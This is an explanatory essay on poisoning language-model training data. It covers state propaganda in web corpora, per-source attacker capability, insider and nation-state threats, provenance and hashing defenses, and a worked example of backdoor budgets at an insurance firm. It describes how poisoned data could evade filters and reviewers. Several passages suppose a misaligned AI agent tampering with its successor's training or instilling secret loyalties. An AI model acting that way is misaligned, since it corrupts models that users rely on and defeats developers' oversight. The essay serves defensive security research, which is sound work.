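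- **Glassbridge:** Most of the articles from this network of pro-China sites never reached the archive. They load through scripts, as advertisements do, so the crawler stored empty pages. Some press releases on the same sites did get through, and the model could recite one of them.

DFRLab concludes that AI training data "has already been compromised", but for Pravda the audit shows only that the articles are available to developers who use Common Crawl without filtering it well. The RT article did reach a model, but RT publishes for human readers and may not have been trying to influence AI. The failure with Doppelgänger is ambiguous too, because a model usually reproduces only text that appears many times in its training data. It may have trained on those pages without memorizing them.

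There is better evidence from China that a government's text can affect a model through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public multilingual training set, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched text that the state had scripted or curated. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that they had trained on it.

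Waight and colleagues then gave an open model additional pretraining on such text. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. These documents were concentrated at the end of training, so the result doesn't establish how much influence they would have if scattered through a full pretraining run.

This may not be data poisoning in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that the state was targeting AI models. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers suspect it is a side effect of how developers train models but worry that governments could exploit it deliberately. A state that controls its country's media has a far larger poison budget than someone posting comments, and its articles don't stand out because they are the normal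 news in that country.

Some developers have begun to filter out propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing every domain in the Pravda network, along with other sites under EU sanctions, and filtering Russian-language text on certain political topics more strictly. Its developers believed that nobody had done this before for a language model, and they accepted that they might lose some genuine public discussion in Russian.

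Blocking known sites has limits, however. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether they supported Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the supporting documents because mainstream sites carried such content too. The best language model scored 0.73 on a measure where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook pages about a narrative for pages endorsing it, so a developer who filtered with them would also lose honest reporting on propaganda.

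## Matching the capability level to each stage of training

A language model may learn from a web crawl, answers written by contractors and a folder on the developer's own servers. Different people can change each source, so the developer has to assign the attacker a separate capability level for each one.

### Four questions about each source

To find the level, a developer can ask:

1. Who can write to the source, counting employees and anyone who might break in?
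2. How much of it could each of them control?
3. Who or what inspects the data, and can anyone change it afterward?
4. Does a record show every change, and could an attacker edit the record?

The attacker's capability level depends mostly on whether they can change the data after its last inspection. If so, they can make arbitrary changes, however careful the inspector was. Otherwise, they can make only changes that the inspector would let through. A tamper-proof record lets the developer confirm that the data entering training is exactly what the inspector saw.

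Attackers with access to the same data source can have different capability levels. A contractor whose answers go to a reviewer can make only limited changes, while an administrator who can edit the file after the review can make arbitrary changes.

The table gives typical answers, which will differ from company to company.

| Source | Who can write to it | How much they control | What inspects it | Record of changes | Level to assume |
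|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pretraining data | Anyone who can publish a page or a comment | A tiny share, but possibly thousands of documents | Automatic filters | Web address and crawl date | Arbitrary, apart from what the filters remove |
| Downloaded data sets | The publisher, and new owners of expired domains | Everything for the publisher, up to a few percent for domain buyers | Often nothing | Hashes, if the publisher supplies them | Arbitrary; hashes stop domain buyers but not the publisher |
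| Contractor-written examples | Individual writers, the supplier, anyone who hacks the supplier | One writer's share, or a whole delivery | Reviewers, often only on a sample | Writer and date, if the supplier shares them | Limited if someone reviews the examples, otherwise arbitrary |
| Preference labels | The people who compare answers | Their own ratings, but not the answers | Comparison with other raters | Rater and date | Label changes only |
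| User feedback | Anyone with an account | As many ratings as their accounts allow | Automatic abuse checks | Account logs | Arbitrary ratings, but only of answers the model will give |
| Model-generated data | Whoever controls the generating model, or the model itself | Possibly every example | Automatic graders | Name and version of the model, if logged | Limited, with a very large budget |
| Internal stores | Employees, hackers, AI agents with access | Possibly everything | Nothing after the last review | Access logs, which an administrator may be able to edit | Arbitrary, unless a tamper-proof record covers every file |

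Preference labels don't fit either level neatly. A rater can't alter the two answers but can pick the worse one every time. Honest raters often disagree, so a reviewer can't easily call a single choice wrong. The poison budget may be a bigger obstacle for the attacker. The attack on preference data that Clarke and colleagues cite failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. If raters have equal workloads, one of 20 would just reach that share, while one of 200 would control only 0.5%.

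### Why post-training data usually takes inside access

Anyone can publish a web page, but few people can add to the sample answers that a company commissions for post-training. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) conclude that poisoning this data mostly requires an insider because most of it comes from private sources.

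An insider also has better information. Someone who plants text on the web, an approach Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", can't tell whether the text will reach the training set. An employee may be able to study the filters and check whether the poison got through.

User feedback is the main exception. Banerjee and Aarne describe users who lead a chatbot into giving biased answers and then rate those answers highly. If the developer trains on the ratings, the model could gradually shift toward such answers without anyone breaking into the company. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, New Zealand and UK agencies, recommends protecting user feedback to the same standard as any other training data.

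Post-training sets are also small enough to read. At a minute per example, one person could read 20,000 sample answers in about 333 hours, or a little over eight weeks of full-time work. An attacker who expects someone to read the data can't use gibberish or openly harmful answers and has to make limited changes.

This pressure exists only if someone reads the data. Banerjee and Aarne think post-training data probably gets less vetting than web data, because companies expect attacks from the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. They have no measurements to support this, but it is plausible. A company in that position might assume that attackers can make only limited changes when nothing prevents them from making arbitrary ones.

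In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee gives another reason for attackers to prefer late stages. He argues that a hidden loyalty is most likely to survive if the attacker inserts it at the end of training, when no further training can wear it away. But he adds that developers keep updating their models after release, so the attacker can't be sure when training is over.

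### Data that a model writes

Many developers now use models to write some of their training data. The attacker could then be a person who tampers with the generating model or its instructions. It could also be the model itself, if it has developed goals that its developer didn't intend.

Model-generated data has to pass automatic graders and perhaps a screening model, which limits what the attacker can put in it. But a compromised generator can affect every example it produces. Some covert attacks require poisoning most or all of a data set, which a generator could do during normal operation but a single contractor could not.

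The risk is greatest when a model learns from its own earlier outputs, because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to record which model generated each example. Forethought suggests extra caution with data generated partway through a training run, when an attacker may have access to the model being trained. The company training the model would use such data only after tracing and vetting its origin.

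### Who the attackers might be

Banerjee and Aarne describe four types of attacker, who differ a good deal in which sources they can reach.

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. A state can break into networks, recruit employees and compromise suppliers, so it could write to any source in the table. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. Insiders already have access, but the threat of prosecution deters them. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives in particular, because executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

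Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed, because such groups have little money or expertise and would mostly have to rely on public data. The fourth type is a misaligned AI agent that tampers with the training of its successor. In early 2026, they thought models probably couldn't do this yet but might be able to soon. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware.

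### Tracked and untracked training data

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's research note of January 2026, sorts companies' defenses against catastrophic poisoning into three plans:

- **Plan A:** The company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, audits the finished model for hidden behavior, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way.
- **Plan B:** The company prevents swaps and audits the model but doesn't track the data.
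- **Plan C:** The company only audits the model.

With Plan A, every example is on record, so the company can filter all of the data before training and keep it to search again if an audit finds something odd. Poisoned examples have to get past both the filter and any later search, which restricts the attacker to limited changes.

With Plan B, an insider can add files that no filter or reviewer sees. These files can contain anything, and the company has only the finished model to examine. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that this puts the company at a disadvantage, since their testers learned much more from a sample of the training data than from questioning the model. With Plan C, the attacker needn't poison anything, because they can train a disloyal model separately and replace the real one with it.

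Davidson suspected that leading AI companies were at Plan C when he wrote. He expects most of them to have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could help build the tracking systems. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he thinks Plan B is most likely. He would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C, where better machine-learning techniques can't help.

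Plan A can still fail if an insider repeatedly tests poison against the company's filters until some of it passes. Davidson suggests hiding the filters' details from most employees. Banerjee and Aarne propose splitting that knowledge between teams, but they point out that this slows the work, could make the filters worse, and gives a lot of power to the few people who understand the whole system.

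### What a record of origin can prove

A company that wants to track its data needs provenance, a record of where each piece came from and who has changed it. The usual tools are hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed, and digital signatures, which identify the person or organization that made a statement about a file.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains what such signatures establish for models and notes that the same approach can work for data sets. One kind of signed statement confirms that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, and another describes the process and inputs that produced it, but neither shows that the contents are harmless.

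Software developers have the same problem. SLSA, a widely used framework for protecting software from tampering, covers many ways of slipping bad code past a reviewer, but its *Source integrity threats* excludes a producer who deliberately submits bad code and follows all the proper steps. Similarly, provenance can stop people who change data secretly, but a contractor hired to supply the data can write poisoned answers, sign every one, and have a flawless provenance record.

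The record also has to identify the exact version that somebody reviewed. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker submits a harmful change together with another that undoes it. The reviewer looks only at the combined result, which is harmless, and the attacker then builds the software from the intermediate version, which still contains the harmful change. A data set that goes through several revisions has the same weakness. Under SLSA, only the version that the reviewer saw counts as reviewed.

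The NSA guidance applies this kind of control to training data. It recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and if the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the company stops the run and looks for the changes. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a research framework that collects such records inside the training pipeline, close to where the data changes.

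Hashes take up little storage. A common type is 32 bytes long, so hashes for a billion documents would fit in 32 gigabytes. Recording everything that happens in training is much harder. Banerjee and Aarne expect major storage problems if a company saves the model at every step, and they warn that many integrity measures slow engineers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

The record proves very little for a web crawl because there is no trusted original to compare a page with. The NSA suggests using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. That would stop someone with a single domain, but an operation like the Pravda network already runs many sites.

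### Whether integrity has security levels yet

A 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, defines five security levels for protecting a model from theft, based on how capable the thieves are. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework that defined security levels for integrity, meaning protection from tampering, or that gave concrete guidance on how to defend it.

This still seems to be true, although parts of such a framework now exist:

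- **The SL5 standard**, which develops RAND's highest level, includes integrity among its goals. According to its *Threat Model*, the standard protects inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model. The expected attackers have the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and up to $1 billion. The standard leaves measures specific to misaligned AI for later versions.
- **CoSAI** describes three levels of maturity for signing models. At the lowest, a developer signs the finished model. At the next, signatures link the model to whatever went into it, and at the highest, software checks detailed records against the company's rules. These levels grade the records and don't indicate which attackers a company could withstand.
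- **NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026)** plans security controls for training, deploying and maintaining models. It assumes a single, moderate level of impact.

For *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society. They reported that the field still lacked systematic security practices, and listed measurable technical standards and auditing methods among the work to be done. They disclose that some of them work for a company that sells security assessments, but the gap they describe matches what the other documents leave out.

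The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses the security of model weights mainly in terms of theft. It notes that some developers have promised to protect their weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitments.

A scale like RAND's would only partly determine whether an attacker can make limited or arbitrary changes. The attacker's resources help determine which sources they can reach, but the changes they can make there depend on who inspects the data, and even an attacker with a billion-dollar budget may have to get past a reviewer.

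### The access that practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was public.

"No access" can be misleading, however, because an outsider who can't access a company's files may still have written some of the public data in them. Among the people who gave that answer, 47.1% used no data from public sources, but about 42% used at least some, and 10% got more than three-quarters of their data from them.

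Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with how much training data researchers let their attackers alter, using a survey by Cinà and colleagues. In 13 of the survey's 16 papers on making a model perform worse overall, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, even more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30%, and in the rest, less. Yet Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 11% of practitioners got between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Most got either less than that or much more. They conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker.

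If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because even if a company takes 20% of its data from the web, no single outsider would normally control all of it.

But the survey may understate the danger in other ways. It relied on what practitioners knew about their own systems, and these figures leave out employees. Respondents were mostly in Europe and North America, and their answers date from 2023. Of the respondents, 48.1% adapted models that somebody else had trained, so poison could reach their models without anyone touching their data.

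More recent backdoors also need so few examples that attackers who control much less than 10% of the data could plant them.

### Whether to plan for arbitrary changes anyway

Some defenders would assume arbitrary changes everywhere, whatever the survey shows, because a defense that works regardless of content doesn't require them to guess what the attacker will write. Access can also change without notice. A supplier may hire a new subcontractor, or an engineer may add a processing step after the review, and a source that allowed only limited changes may then allow arbitrary ones. Survey respondents also can't report an intruder they haven't discovered.

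Filters alone are unlikely to make up for this. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned data. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant about 250,000. They calculate that this would still be only 0.00029% of the training data for a very large model.

The opposing view is that planning for the worst case everywhere wastes effort. On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee against flipped labels covered almost 100 times as many examples as the one against replaced pictures. A company whose attackers can change only labels would give up nearly all of that protection by preparing for arbitrary changes. Teams that assume an attacker can change anything may also test their filters only on obvious poison.

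Banerjee's essay gives another reason to look beyond the data. He expects anyone who wants to instill a secret loyalty to have an automated AI researcher do the technical work. At some point that person has to tell the AI what they want, in more or less plain language, and the company can monitor those conversations. It can also test the finished model for loyalty to particular people. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes all relevant insiders.

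These are good ideas, but they work best against junior employees. The people Banerjee worries about most, company leaders and state agents, are also the most likely to get around the monitoring. He isn't confident that AI companies have the necessary logging in place.

Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate what an attacker can write from how many examples they can add (their budget). Grosse and colleagues show that researchers often assume too large a budget, but not that attackers lack freedom over what they write. For a source that nobody reads, a developer can assume that the attacker could write anything but could add only a realistic number of examples, such as everything one contractor could submit.

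The effort needed to prepare for arbitrary changes also depends on the defense. Detectors and mathematical guarantees take a lot of effort, while access controls take little because a hash check rejects an altered file regardless of what changed. So it makes sense to assume arbitrary changes when deciding who can write to a data store, and to be more selective about making that assumption for the other defenses.

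### A firm with 20,000 examples

Suppose an insurance firm wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. It downloads an open model and trains it further on 20,000 sample answers. Its staff wrote 12,000 of them, and it bought the other 8,000 from a supplier, where 40 writers produced 200 each. All the files are in a shared folder that 15 employees can edit.

One dishonest writer controls 200 examples, or 1% of the total. That is more than twice the 50 to 90 examples used to put a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If nobody reads the purchased answers, this writer can put anything in them.

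Suppose 60 of the writer's answers are obviously poisoned. If someone at the firm reads 400 of the 8,000 purchased answers at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned answer. Reading ten from each writer takes the same time, under seven hours, and raises the chance to about 97%. If the firm knows who wrote each answer, it can then pull everything else by that writer.

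After this review, the writer can risk only limited changes. But if the poison is so subtle that a reader would recognize only one poisoned answer in a hundred, they would have only a 45% chance of noticing any, even if they read all 8,000 answers. The firm could also ask the supplier which answers a model wrote, and which model. Answers from a model related to the firm's own would deserve the most suspicion.

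**The supplier**, or someone who hacks it, controls 8,000 examples, or 40% of the total. This is more than enough for a backdoor but may not be enough for a covert bias that affects every conversation. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, strongly poisoned answers had no effect when half the data was clean. The NSA recommends that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known poison, which is useful but doesn't rule out poison the supplier is unaware of.

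The 15 employees with access to the folder are the most powerful attackers here because any of them could change all 20,000 answers after the review. The firm can prevent this by computing a hash of the reviewed file, keeping it where those employees can't edit it, and having the training program reject any file that doesn't match. A second person should approve changes to the program, because otherwise whoever maintains it could turn off the check.

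The firm could also add more clean examples to outnumber any poison, as the NSA guidance recommends. That could help against an attack that depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, but it would do little against a simple backdoor and might even strengthen it.

None of these measures covers the downloaded model. Its developer probably pretrained it on web data, where outsiders could have planted almost anything that the filters would pass. The firm can't inspect that data or repeat the training. A signature on the model would prove only that the firm has the file the developer released.
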